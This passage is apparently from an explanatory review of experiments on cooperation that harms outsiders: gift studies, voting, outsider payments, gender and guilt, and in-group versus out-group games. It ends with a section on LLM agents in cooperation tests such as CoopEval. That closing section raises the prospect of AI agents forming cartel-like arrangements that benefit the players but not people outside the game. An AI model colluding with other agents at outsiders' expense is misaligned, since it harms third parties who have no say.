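Johnsen and Kvaløy cite two more studies with similar findings. Xiaofei Pan and Erte Xiao found in 2016 that recipients favoured a gift-giver even when a third party paid and the outcome was less efficient. Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Juanjuan Meng (2013) sent pairs of trained actors, posing as patients, to doctors in Chinese hospitals. If the first actor gave the doctor a small gift, the doctor gave better service and was less likely to prescribe unnecessary, costly drugs. When the first actor introduced the second as a friend, the friend also got better service. Obligation can therefore extend to a giver's friend who gave nothing, but an anonymous outsider lacks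 that personal connection.

None of these gift studies is a prisoner's dilemma. The recipient usually decides after seeing the gift, so doesn't need to guess whether the giver will cooperate. The studies support the idea that a favour can outweigh a third party's loss, as do the favours that Delaney and Jacobson's insiders traded and the related experiments on bribery. They are less useful for explaining why two people who move at the same time would start to cooperate.

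### When insiders can talk

Talking could help or hurt outsiders. It lets insiders make promises, which helps them trust each other, but it also gives anyone worried about the outsiders a chance to object.

*Provision of environmental public goods* (Blanco, Haller and Walker, 2016) summarises a 1990 study by Schwartz-Shea and Simmons in which insiders who could communicate cooperated more. The added cooperation increased outsiders' losses and reduced the total payoff.

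The experiment had no version without an outsider, so we can't tell whether talking would have raised cooperation even more if no outsider had lost anything. The groups did take some notice of who was losing, since their behaviour depended on how deserving the charity seemed. A group that has talked can more reliably carry out whatever it decides, whether that is to spare a charity it admires or to take money from one it doesn't.

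Who takes part in the decision seems to matter more than whether people talk. In Engel and Rockenbach's 2014 experiment, all seven members of the group voted before they knew who would be an outsider, and contributions that harmed outsiders fell. In a 2014 study by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, which Blanco and colleagues describe, voting also protected people who had no vote. One generation could use up a resource or leave some for the next. The resource ran out when individuals decided for themselves, because a minority took too much, but it lasted when the group voted on how much to take.

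The next generation had no vote in that study, so having a say can't be what protected it. One plausible reason voting helped is that it overrules the greedy few. It also removes the worry that if you hold back, somebody else will take what you left.

A group's decision rule also affects how it treats outsiders. Blanco and colleagues report a 2010 experiment by Matthew Ellman and Paul Pezanis-Christou in which groups made decisions that affected a passive outsider. Groups that acted on the average of their members' proposals took more account of the outsider than groups that had a boss or had to reach consensus. Averaging lets each member who cares about the outsider move the result a little, while under a consensus rule that member may have to give way or hold up everyone else.

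### Can outsiders pay for better treatment?

An outsider who can't vote or talk to the insiders may still be able to pay them to defect. If cooperation does more harm than good overall, such a payment can leave everyone better off. In Stavanger, moving from joint cooperation to joint defection gives the organisation 50 units and costs the two players 30 between them, so the organisation could pay them 20 each and all three would gain.

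Blanco and colleagues tested payments like this at the University of Innsbruck in 2015, in a public goods game where contributions help outsiders instead of harming them. Each group had four insiders and four outsiders, who all had 100 units each. Only insiders could contribute, and every unit in the fund paid 0.4 units to each of the eight people. Contributing a unit cost the contributor a net 0.6 units and raised the group's total by 2.2.

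After five ordinary rounds, some groups played ten more with no change. In others, outsiders could send money to the insiders, who shared it equally. With donations, the insiders kept the money whatever they did. With contracts, they received one unit from the outsiders' pool for each unit they put in the fund, until the pool ran out, and the outsiders got back anything left over.

| Last ten rounds | Share of insiders' money contributed |
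|---|---|
| No payments possible | 24.6% |
| Donations | 14.5% |
| Contracts | 13.9% |

Contributions were lower with both kinds of payment, even though outsiders at first offered 30% of their money as donations and 38% under contracts. Their offers then fell round by round. Under contracts, insiders contributed so little that they collected only 69% of what the outsiders had offered.

The incentives explain much of this. Under a contract, an insider who contributes a unit gets back 0.4 from the fund and 0.25 from the outsiders' pool, because the other three insiders take the rest of the payment. The total return is 0.65, so keeping the unit still pays better. Because the whole group shares the reward, each insider is still tempted to let the others earn it.

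The outsiders also lost by donating, which gave them good reason to stop. Insiders raised their contributions to the fund by about a third of a unit for each unit they received, so each unit donated returned only about 0.5 units to the four outsiders combined.

Contributions were lower in groups with payments than in groups without them, which is harder to explain. Without payments, insiders gave more when the other insiders had given more in the previous round. When payments were possible, that link was no longer significant, and insiders responded to the outsiders' offers instead. Conditional cooperation among insiders may have weakened as their attention shifted to the outsiders, so that contributions fell along with the offers.

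Blanco and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that insiders were punishing outsiders for sending less than insiders expected, but the gap between expected and actual payments didn't predict contributions. The other was that insiders resented outsiders for earning about 25% more than they did in the first five rounds. To test this, the researchers ran extra sessions in which outsiders could donate from the start, before a difference in earnings could develop. Contributions and donations were about as low as in the original sessions.

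This is discouraging for downstream farmers who hope to pay a valley to build a smaller dam, but their case is different. Insiders in Innsbruck had to cooperate to earn the payment, whereas insiders whose cooperation does harm would be paid to stop, which each could do alone and would gain from even without the payment. That should make the outsiders' task easier in a one-shot game. In a long partnership, the payment would have to make up for the insiders' lost future gains from cooperating. In Stavanger, two players who cooperate until the other defects can expect 160 units each from a match, compared with 100 if they both defected throughout. The organisation would have to offer each of them more than 60 units, which it could afford because it would gain 200.

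## Who holds back when an outsider would be harmed?

In almost every experiment described so far, some insiders gained at an outsider's expense and others refused to. Researchers have tried to predict who will refuse from how people share money, their gender, and how easily they feel guilt or shame. Guilt and shame look the most promising, but the evidence for all three predictors is weaker than the published summaries suggest.

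### Measuring how people share money

Psychologists call the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff, compared with their own, social value orientation. Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) define it in these terms and say that it predicts choices in social dilemmas. A common test, the Triple Dominance Measure, consists of nine choices like this one, in points:

| Option | You get | The other person gets | Orientation |
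|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 80 | Competitive |
| B | 540 | 280 | Individualistic |
| C | 480 | 480 | Prosocial |

Option B pays you the most. If you choose C instead, you give up 60 points so that the other person gets 200 more, so the weight you put on their payoff is at least 60/200, or 0.3. If you choose A, you give up 60 points so that they get 200 less, so the weight is −0.3 or lower. Researchers usually assign someone to a type if at least six of the nine answers match it, and leave everyone else unclassified.

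In Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, the authors introduced a test with a continuous score. You divide money between yourself and another person in six decisions, each offering a range of splits. One range runs from 50 for you and 100 for the other person to 85 for you and 15 for them. The score is an angle:

angle = arctan((average for the other person − 50) / (average for you − 50))

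If you averaged 100 for yourself and 50 for the other person, your angle would be 0°. An average of 85 each would give 45°. A negative angle means the other person got less than 50 on average.

The two tests can disagree about who is competitive. In the range above, the split of 85 and 15 pays you the most and puts you furthest ahead, so selfish and competitive people both choose it. "Prosocial" is also ambiguous, because you might choose C in the first test out of generosity or a preference for equal shares.

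Both tests involve only one other person, so they can't separately measure how much weight someone gives to a partner and to an outsider. This is their main limitation for predicting how people treat outsiders.

### The same dilemma with different outsiders

Van der Iest and colleagues paid 176 students in South Carolina to each play one of four versions of a prisoner's dilemma once. The outsiders were real people who had just finished other experiments. The head counts are calculated from the percentages.

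| Outsider | Cooperated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 43 | 30.2% |
| Unaffected | 17 of 44 | 38.6% |
| Harmed by cooperation | 8 of 44 | 18.2% |
| Helped by cooperation | 13 of 45 | 28.9% |

None of the versions with an outsider differed significantly from the version without one. The only significant difference was between the versions with a harmed and an unaffected outsider (p = 0.028), which is weak evidence given six possible comparisons. The 12-point drop from the version with no outsider has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

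Cooperating in the harmful version never raised the three people's combined payoff, so people who cared equally about the partner and the outsider, and no more about either than about themselves, would have had no reason to do it. The eight who did cooperate presumably cared more about the partner than about the outsider, or hadn't thought about the outsider.

The students then made a second, hypothetical choice after the outsider's highest payoff was raised or lowered by $2. In the harmful version, lowering it from $5 to $3 means the three people get more in total from joint cooperation than from joint defection ($6 versus $5). Raising it to $7 means they get less ($6 versus $9). Neither change significantly affected what people chose. This is weak evidence that they weren't considering the three people's total payoff, since only about 22 people faced each change and no money was at stake.

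### Did prosocial people protect the outsider?

In a second study, at the University of Groningen, 124 students each took the Triple Dominance Measure of social value orientation and then played all four versions of the game for imaginary money. Van der Iest and colleagues kept only the 73 who answered every question about the rules correctly. Cooperation was 35.6% with no outsider, 36.1% when the outsider was unaffected, 26.7% when cooperating harmed them and 33.3% when it helped them. These rates did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.12).

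Three of those percentages are impossible with 73 people, since 26 cooperators would make 35.6% and 27 would make 37.0%. The percentages fit if the 292 choices were split 73, 72, 75 and 72 among the four versions, so a few choices may have been recorded under the wrong version.

The researchers counted each person's prosocial and competitive answers instead of sorting people into types. Adding these counts to the analysis, and letting their effect differ between versions, significantly improved its fit (p = 0.004). The table shows how much one more answer of each kind changed a person's response to the outsider, divided by the standard error. The researchers treated values above 2 or below -2 as significant.

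| Effect of one more answer | Compared with no outsider | Compared with an unaffected outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, cooperation helps the outsider | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Prosocial, cooperation harms the outsider | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Competitive, cooperation helps the outsider | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| Competitive, cooperation harms the outsider | −2.0 | −0.5 |

In line with the first column, the abstract reports that prosocial people cooperate more when this helps an outsider but don't defect more when cooperation harms one, and that competitive people do the opposite. If that were right, many prosocial people would be coalitional cooperators, who help their partner however much this harms the outsider.

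The results differ in the second column, which compares harmful cooperation with the version where the outsider was unaffected. Here, more prosocial people did cut back when cooperation was harmful, and the result for competitive people disappeared. This comparison is better because it separates the effect of the harm from the effect of having a third person present. Everyone also played the version without an outsider first, so the first column partly reflects the order of play.

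The competitive result was doubtful because it contradicted the researchers' prediction. Participants averaged only 0.7 competitive answers out of nine, so a few people may account for the result.

The clearest finding about prosocial people is that the more prosocial answers someone gave, the more their cooperation rose from the version that harmed the outsider to the one that helped (3.2 standard errors). They seem to care about outsiders, but it is less clear whether they care enough to let a partner down. Nobody in this study had money at stake.

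### Do women hold back more than men?

*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (Haucap, Heldman and Rau, 2022, revised January 2023) reports an online experiment with a larger sample and real money. The participants were students in Düsseldorf, and 382 of them provided usable data, 258 as insiders. Two insiders each chose a "high price" or a "low price", and the outsider lost money only if both chose the high one.

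| Insiders' choices | Insiders earn (€) | Outsider earns (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (high price) | 14 + 14 | 3 | 31 |
| One cooperates | 8 + 16 | 6 | 30 |
| Both defect (low price) | 10 + 10 | 6 | 26 |

In the baseline, the outsider got €6 whatever happened.

Cooperation raises the total payoff here even after counting the outsider's loss, so a welfarist would always choose the high price. People who cooperate in the baseline but not in the harmful version must care about something other than the total. They may be strongly averse to harm, but they need not be. If you expect your partner to cooperate, cooperating costs you €2, gives your partner €6 and, in the harmful version, takes €3 from the outsider. Someone who values a euro for the partner or the outsider half as much as a euro of their own would count cooperating as a €1 gain in the baseline and a €0.50 loss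 in the harmful version.

Each insider played two games of either the baseline or the harmful version, with a new partner in the second. This table shows results from the first game, with head counts calculated from the percentages.

| First game | Women who cooperated | Men who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33 of 63 (52%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Harmful version | 25 of 79 (32%) | 32 of 69 (46%) |

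Overall, cooperation fell from 52% to 38% (p = 0.030). It fell by 21 percentage points among women (p = 0.013) and by a statistically insignificant 5 points among men (p = 0.620). Haucap and colleagues attribute the fall to women.

Women's cooperation dropped significantly when it harmed an outsider and men's did not, but this doesn't show that the two drops differ. The women's drop was 16 points larger than the men's, with a margin of error of about 25 points. In the researchers' own regression, which controls for what players expected of their partner, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it is no longer significant when they add personality measures. Within the harmful version, the gap between men's and women's cooperation has a p-value of 0.066. The researchers predicted the direction of this gap in advance, which would justify halving the p-value, but the result is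 still weak evidence about men and women in general.

Women were no more pessimistic than men about their partners, since 57% of women and 49% of men expected their partner to cooperate, a difference that chance could easily explain. When asked whose payoffs they had focused on in the harmful version, 48% of women and 49% of men chose the answer that mentioned only themselves and their partner.

### Guilt and shame

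After the games, insiders filled in part of a psychological questionnaire called TOSCA-3. It describes nine everyday mishaps, such as forgetting a lunch with a friend, and asks people how likely they would be to have each of several reactions. Thinking "I'm inconsiderate" counts towards shame, and wanting to make it up to the friend counts towards guilt. Haucap and colleagues combined the two into a single score.

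In the harmful version, 52% of women with scores at or below the median cooperated, compared with 22% of women with higher scores (p = 0.008). Women with low scores cooperated as often as women in the baseline, where the score didn't predict cooperation. We would expect this if guilt or shame about the outsider made people hold back. For men, the same comparison was not significant (p = 0.113).

Again, the groups are small. Judging from the percentages, about 25 women had low scores and 54 had high ones. Players answered the questionnaire after the games, so a player who had just chosen the high price may have had a reason to play down how guilty they usually feel.

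The questionnaire also doesn't measure guilt aversion in the economists' sense, which is a reluctance to disappoint other people's expectations. Another of its nine mishaps is hitting an animal on the road, and someone can feel terrible about that without having disappointed anyone. The result supports the broader idea that people who readily feel bad about causing harm are less willing to cause it, but it can't show that Engel and Zhurakhovska were right to single out guilt aversion in their own experiment.

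Haucap and colleagues also measured social value orientation with the six-decision test, but combined it with patience into one score. Men who were both more patient and more selfish by this score cooperated more in the harmful version, while the score made no difference among women. With a single score, we can't tell which of the two traits mattered.

Players' expectations of their partner mattered more than any of these traits. In the harmful version, players who believed their partner would cooperate were about 42 percentage points more likely to cooperate themselves. Players stated these beliefs after choosing and weren't paid for accuracy, so some may have reported beliefs that justified their choice.

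### What happened when players learned about their partner

Before the second game, each insider learned the new partner's gender, age and number of semesters at university. Men in the harmful version then cooperated much less (p = 0.003), while women's cooperation hardly changed.

| Harmful version | Women who cooperated | Men who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 25 of 79 (32%) | 32 of 69 (46%) |
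| Second game | 27 of 79 (34%) | 17 of 69 (25%) |
| Both games | 33% | 36% |

The second-game figures are calculated from the percentages of players who changed their choice. The gender gap reverses in that game, but it isn't significant there either (p = 0.205). Over the two games together, men and women cooperated at nearly the same rate. Harm to outsiders reduced cooperation in the second game from 47% in the baseline to 30% (p = 0.005), so this finding is firmer than the one about gender.

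Haucap, Heldman and Rau changed their account of when and why men cooperated less. In *Gender and collusion* (2021), they reported that men cooperated less when their partner was a man, and linked this to fear of betrayal. In the 2023 version, which covers the same 382 people, they reported that men stopped cooperating mainly when their partner was a woman, because the men expected women to defect.

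The percentages in the two versions fit the following head counts for men in the harmful version.

| Partner in the second game | Men | Cooperated in the first game | Of those, stopped cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 43 | 23 (53%) | 14 (61%) |
| Man | 26 | 9 (35%) | 5 (56%) |

If these counts are right, men who had cooperated stopped at almost the same rate whether their new partner was a man or a woman. The men who would later face a woman had already cooperated more in the first game, when nobody knew anything about their partner. That chance difference could explain both why men paired with men cooperated less overall and why cooperation fell more among men paired with women.

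The men's drop may have a simpler explanation. Learning any personal details could have made the decision feel less anonymous, or playing again could have given them time to reconsider. The anonymous game always came first, so the design can't separate these possibilities. Playing twice can't be the whole explanation, since cooperation in the baseline didn't fall significantly.

The abstract of the journal article *Gender and cooperation in the presence of negative externalities* (Haucap, Heldman and Rau, 2024) says that harm to outsiders particularly affects guilt-averse women, but it doesn't mention the partner's gender.

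### Does the gender difference appear elsewhere?

There seems to be no direct replication, and the closest comparable study had the opposite result. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's repeated game, women cooperated more than men when cooperation cost the student organisation money. The games differ too much for one result to refute the other, but two small studies with conflicting results are a poor basis for a general claim.

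Results from related experiments are also mixed. *Normative conflict and the gender gap in cooperation* (Nikiforakis, Reuben and Stüber, 2024) reanalysed three published studies and found that women cooperated significantly less than men only where people gained different amounts from cooperating. An outsider who loses is an extreme case of unequal gains, so this fits the result from the first Düsseldorf game. But women in unequal groups might cooperate less because they object to the inequality or because they doubt that others will contribute, and neither reason has much to do with protecting an outsider.

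*Risk externalities and gender* describes an experiment in which people chose between investments that could also harm others. Both men and women took fewer risks when others could be harmed. Women acting alone did no worse for society than men, but in groups their investments brought lower returns to society than men's. If women generally tended to protect outsiders, their investments in groups should have brought higher returns to society than men's.

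In *Gender and cooperative preferences*, Furtner, Kocher and colleagues describe the evidence on gender as inconclusive even for ordinary dilemmas. They argue that the mixed results make sense after accounting for what people expect from others and how willing they are to match it.

Haucap and colleagues suggest that having more women in management could reduce price fixing and fraud, though they call for more research on repeated dealings and on who becomes a manager. They also cite evidence that women who take on leadership may adjust to what they see as the norms of business, including unethical ones. A student's single choice in an online game differs greatly from a manager's decision, and the gender gap in that game was gone by the second round.

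### What ordinary cooperation tells you about restraint

Cooperating with a partner doesn't show how someone would treat an outsider. In the Düsseldorf baseline, women with high and low guilt scores behaved alike, but the two groups behaved very differently from each other when cooperation harmed an outsider. Their baseline choices therefore didn't show which of them felt guilty easily.

Sharing money with a stranger isn't a reliable substitute either, as Engel and Zhurakhovska found with their dictator-style task.

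The published percentages imply a limit on how well baseline cooperation could predict behaviour in the harmful version. In the first Düsseldorf game, 52% of insiders cooperated in the baseline and 38% did when an outsider could lose €3. If the two groups were alike, at most about three quarters of baseline cooperators would still cooperate when an outsider could be harmed. In Bonn, where cooperation fell much further, at most one in four would do so when the loss was largest. The true shares are lower if some people cooperate only when there is an outsider to harm.

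The actual share can't be calculated from the Düsseldorf data because each insider saw only one version. The Groningen students played both, but van der Iest and colleagues didn't report how many of those who cooperated without an outsider still cooperated when it harmed one.

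## Is harmful cooperation loyalty to insiders or hostility to outsiders?

When one move both helps a partner and harms an outsider, observers can't tell from the choice alone whether the player regrets the harm, ignores it or wants it. Psychologists who study conflict between groups face the same problem with soldiers and gang members, who help their own side and hurt the other with one act. They distinguish in-group favouritism ("in-group love") from out-group hostility ("out-group hate") and have designed games that separate the two.

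In these games, the people who lose money also make choices and can usually cause harm in return. That makes them more like rivals than bystanders, so only some of the results apply to outsiders who can't act.

### A dilemma inside each group and another between them

*The Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma Game as a Model of Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein) proposed a game in which giving to your own group takes money from another group. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) used a simple version with two groups of three. Each person can keep €40 or pay it into their group's fund. Paying gives €20 to each member of the payer's group, including the payer, and takes €20 from each member of the other group.

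If you pay, you lose €20, your two partners gain €40 between them, and the three rivals lose €60, so the six of you together lose €40. The table shows what you earn if everyone in a group does the same thing.

| | Other group keeps its money | Other group pays |
|---|---|---|
| Your group keeps its money | €40 | −€20 |
| Your group pays | €60 | €0 |

A group earns more by paying, whatever the other group does, but if both groups pay, everyone ends up with nothing. Goren and Bornstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma between the two groups, in addition to the ordinary dilemma within each group. For example, soldiers who fight are cooperating with their comrades, but the two armies would cooperate with each other by staying at home.

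If you put weight a on each partner's payoff and b on each rival's, paying changes your utility by −20 + 40a − 60b. A player with a = 0.6 and b = 0 gains 4 and pays. A player with a = 0 and b = −0.4, who doesn't care about the partners and wants the rivals to lose, also gains 4 and pays. Keeping the money is also ambiguous, because you may be selfish or unwilling to hurt the other group.

People sometimes cooperate more when cooperating harms another group. In a 1994 study by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, described in Weisel and Zultan's *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, people cooperated about twice as often in the two-group game as in a single-group dilemma. But the difference may not last. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play both games for 40 rounds. Players were more likely to cooperate in the two-group game at first, but cooperation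 declined and the difference disappeared. In the repeated game in Stavanger, by contrast, the extra cooperation appeared only in later matches.

### A harmless way to help

In *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) added another fund, which helps your group without affecting the other group. With Weisel and Böhm's amounts, the choices have these effects compared with keeping your €40.

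| You pay €40 into | You | Your two partners together | Three rivals together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful fund | −€20 | +€40 | −€60 | −€40 |
| The harmless fund | −€20 | +€40 | €0 | +€20 |

Both funds cost you the same and help your partners equally, so loyalty gives you no reason to prefer the one that harms the rivals. You would prefer it only if you wanted to hurt them or wanted your group to finish further ahead of them. The game doesn't separate these two motives.

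According to Weisel and Böhm, players in the 2008 experiment gave about 30% of their money when the only fund harmed the other group. When they could also give to a harmless fund, they put only about 6% into the harmful one and gave more in total. Loyalty therefore explains most of what people gave in the single-fund game, and some of those who kept their money were probably reluctant to do harm.

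Players who did not care about the rivals would have no reason to prefer either fund, since they would gain the same from both. If all the contributors had been like this and had picked a fund at random, about half of their contributions would have gone to the harmful fund. The actual share was much lower, so most contributors seem to have cared about the rivals at least enough to avoid harming them when avoiding harm cost them nothing.

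That may not be much. If the harmless fund cost you €6 more than the harmful one, you would choose it only if 60b were more than 6, that is, if b were above 0.1.

A 2012 follow-up, which Weisel and Böhm also describe, created a history of conflict by offering only the harmful fund for several rounds. Players still preferred the harmless fund when it became available.

### When the groups dislike each other

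Strangers an experimenter has just sorted into groups have little reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs. They told each fan that the other group supported the same club, another club in the league or a historic rival, such as Schalke for a Dortmund fan. In a second study, 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties faced supporters of the same party, a natural coalition partner, an opposing party or the far-right NPD.

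Some participants played the original game with only a harmful fund, and others could also choose the harmless one. A third set chose between a fund that helped only their own group and one that gave €20 to all six people, so they could help the rivals at no cost to themselves or their partners.

In both studies, more people contributed when they could do so without harming the other group. Among fans, 83% contributed when they had a harmless option and 58% when they did not. Among students, the figures were 68% and 36%. The higher figures combine the two versions with a harmless option. The next table shows how often people who contributed picked the option that was worse for the other group. I calculated the shares from the published regressions, so they are approximate.

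| Other group | Harmed it when they could have left it alone | Declined to help it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Fans of the same club | 33% | 13% |
| Fans of another club | 22% | 37% |
| Fans of a historic rival | 33% | 68% |
| Supporters of the same party | 11% | 15% |
| Supporters of a coalition partner | 11% | 29% |
| Supporters of an opposing party | 17% | 33% |
| Supporters of the NPD | 49% | 85% |

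Football fans harmed fellow fans of their own club about as often as they harmed fans of their worst rival. Hatred is an unlikely motive for harming fellow fans, so many of these choices must have had another cause, such as wanting to win the game or misreading the payoffs. The fans also had little chance of being paid for their decisions, since only six of the 395 were. A small share of harmful choices against outsiders is therefore weak evidence of hostility unless people harm their own side less often.

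By that standard, rivalry between football clubs or mainstream parties had little effect on how often people chose harm. Hostility to the NPD was much clearer, and it also appeared when harm was the only way to help one's group. About half of the students contributed when this harmed NPD supporters, compared with about a quarter when it harmed supporters of their own party. People who wouldn't pay €20 to give their partners €40 may pay it if this also costs somebody they despise €60. With a = 0.3, a player keeps the money when b is zero but pays once b falls below about −0.13.

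Even against the NPD, about half of the contributors chose the harmless fund. Far fewer were willing to help, although the choice of fund changed the rivals' earnings by €60 in each game. A player with a fixed weight b would respond to those €60 the same way in both games. This suggests that people treat doing harm differently from declining to help. Weisel and Böhm connect this difference to a general tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions.

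### A fund that helps both groups

The games above cannot distinguish some motives. The two-fund game has no fund that helps both groups, so people who care equally about both may choose the harmless fund and look like people who care only about their own group. *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation* (Aaldering and Böhm, 2020) added an option that helps both groups. In its game, each group has four members, and a token you keep is worth 1 to you.

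| Where the token goes | You | Your three partners together | Four rivals together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You keep it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful fund | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Own-group fund | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Fund for both groups | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Aaldering and Böhm call the motives behind the three funds strong parochialism, weak parochialism and universalism. Moving a token from the own-group fund to the fund for both groups costs you 0.1 and your partners 0.3 in total, and gives the rivals 1.6. If you put weight a on your partners' payoffs and b on the rivals', the move is worthwhile when 1.6b is more than 0.1 + 0.3a. With a = 1, this means b must be above 0.25. A welfarist always makes the move, and a coalitional cooperator never does.

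Two online experiments involved American Democrats and Republicans. A third, in a laboratory, involved students grouped by whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of objects on a screen. Each participant had ten tokens. The percentages for the online experiments are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

| Share of tokens | First online experiment (62 people) | Second online experiment (94) | Students (180) |
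|---|---|---|---|
| Fund for both groups | 33% | 28% | 24% |
| Own-group fund | 25% | 32% | 26% |
| Harmful fund | 12% | 14% | 9% |
| Kept | 30% | 26% | 42% |

In each experiment, the own-group fund and the fund for both groups received similar shares. Many people therefore chose to help only their own group, even when they could have helped twice as many people at little extra cost. Roughly one token in ten went to the harmful fund. Some of those may have been mistakes, as the football fans' choices suggest, so the share given out of hostility was probably smaller. Democrats and Republicans hurt each other only slightly more than students in arbitrary groups did, though the samples differ too much for a close comparison.

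People also gave more to harmless funds when one of them benefited both groups. In the first experiment, the two harmless funds together received 58% of tokens, compared with 42% for the only harmless fund in the two-fund game, which other participants played. Aaldering and Böhm think that people who wanted to help everybody held back in the two-fund game because neither fund did that. If so, people who contribute little in a game with few options can still be quite generous.

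In three earlier experiments, reported in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues found less support for universal cooperation. People preferred cooperation that helped only their own group, but they did less of it when it hurt the other group. The researchers found no evidence that people wanted to maximise the gap between the groups.

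Aaldering and Böhm also asked who chose which fund. Students with a more prosocial score on the six-decision test of social value orientation kept less and gave more to the fund that helped both groups (a correlation of 0.22). Their scores did not predict giving to the own-group fund or the harmful fund. Empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, was correlated with giving to the own-group fund (0.20) but had no clear relationship with giving to both groups, although the researchers had predicted one. A correlation of 0.2 explains only about 4% of the differences between people, but the empathy result is a reason not to assume that a compassionate person will protect outsiders.

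The general preference for one's own group is well established. Aaldering and Böhm cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu as evidence, but point out that researchers use "parochialism" for both ignoring other groups and disliking them. *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes a newer tool, tried in societies including the United States and Ethiopia, that measures altruism separately from parochialism. The parochialism test covers both favouring your own group and disadvantaging others so, going by that description, a high score would not by itself show which a person was doing.

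### Rivals can threaten you and bystanders can't

A person who contributes in these games may be responding to a threat. If you expect the other group to take €20 from each of your partners with every payment it makes, you might pay to make up their losses or to retaliate in advance. In a repeated version, players contributed more when experimenters made the other group compete harder, and less when they made it compete less. Outsiders such as downstream farmers or a cartel's customers pose no such threat.

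Weisel and Zultan separated the threat a group faces from the harm it does, using 444 participants in Jena. Each member of a three-person group could pay 50 units to give all three members 30 each, so the payer lost 20 and the two partners gained a total of 60. In the two-sided conflict, each payment also took 30 from every member of the other group. In the one-sided version, only one group, called the attackers, could harm the other, called the victims. Victims could still pay to benefit their own group, but their payments didn't affect the attackers.

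The attackers' position is the closest these games come to cooperation that harms a passive outsider. Each payment cost the victims 90 and gained the attackers 40, so their combined total fell by 50. Weisel and Zultan found that behaviour depended on whether people could be harmed by the other group, not on whether they could harm it. Being under threat is therefore the more likely reason people cooperate more in two-group games, and we shouldn't expect the same increase when the people harmed are bystanders.

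The finding also suggests that harming the victims did not by itself make attackers cooperate less. This is closer to Delaney and Jacobson's result with remote outsiders than to the result in Bonn, where insiders' cooperation fell sharply as the outsider's loss grew. People may think about their own side first when they belong to a group of three and have another group to compare it with, whereas the Bonn insiders faced only one partner and one bystander.

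The wording of the instructions also mattered. They described the payoffs either by comparing how many people in each group had paid or by listing what each person's payment did to every other person. People who saw the threat as aimed at their group contributed more, while those who saw it as aimed at themselves contributed less. Experiments with passive outsiders usually describe the harm person by person, so they may encourage group loyalty less than a real cartel or army does.

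### How to find out whether harm is the goal

The same method can be used when the outsiders are bystanders, even where the results don't carry over. If players have a harmless way to help their partners and still choose the harmful one, the harm is probably part of what they want. If they switch to the harmless option, the harm was a side effect of helping their partners.

In the gift game, you pay $3 to give your partner $5, and the outsider loses $4. Suppose you could also give your partner $5 without affecting the outsider. This table shows what each type of player would choose when the harmless gift also costs $3 and when it costs $3.50.

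| Player | a | b | Harmless gift costs the same | Harmless gift costs 50 cents more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| Coalitional | 1 | 0 | Either gift | Harmful gift |
| Welfarist | 1 | 1 | Harmless gift | Harmless gift |
| Strongly harm-averse | 1 | 3 | Harmless gift | Harmless gift |
| Gains from outsiders' losses | 0.5 | −1 | Harmful gift | Harmful gift |

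When both gifts have the same price, only a player who gains from outsiders' losses has a reason to choose the harmful one. Charging more for the harmless gift shows which players are indifferent to outsiders and which will pay to spare them. A player who would otherwise give the harmful gift will pay up to 4b dollars extra to spare the outsider a $4 loss, so a player who will pay up to 40 cents extra has a b of 0.1.

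The same addition would help to explain the Stavanger result. Players there could be given another move that helps a partner exactly as much as cooperating does, while the student organisation still receives its money. Partners who had grown loyal to each other should switch to that move.

Adding a harmless gift can influence people in other ways, though. It draws attention to the harm in the other gift, and players may guess that the experimenter wants them to avoid it. Aaldering and Böhm considered a similar objection, that the number of options might itself change behaviour. They found that contributions to the same fund did not differ significantly between games with different numbers of options, but they could not rule out a small difference in contributions to the harmful fund in the first experiment. An experiment with bystanders should therefore also include a group that has only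 the harmful gift. Comparing the two groups would show how many people do harm only when they have no harmless way to help a partner.

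## What have tests of AI agents shown about cooperation at others' expense?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also play these games. A program sends the model the rules and the history so far as text, and the model replies with a move. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM agent. They want to know how well these agents cooperate because companies have begun to let agents trade, negotiate and divide work with one another.

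In the usual tests, only the players have payoffs, so cooperation benefits everyone with a payoff. A few recent studies include someone who can lose when agents cooperate, but those harmed are mostly rivals or teammates who also make moves in the game.

### Cooperation scores count only the players

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the partner gains 2. When the agents played each game once, every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned at length before answering. The agents were told to pursue their own payoffs, so they may have defected more out of obedience than selfishness.

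The researchers then added four arrangements that can give players a reason to cooperate: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting a mediator play for them, and letting them sign contracts to pay each other. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repetition was much less effective when partners kept changing.

CoopEval requires an arrangement for cooperation to let rational players reach outcomes that they all prefer to the one they would otherwise get. A cartel agreement meets that standard because it makes every seller better off. CoopEval's contracts can compensate a player for harm that another player causes, but people outside the game can't sign them.

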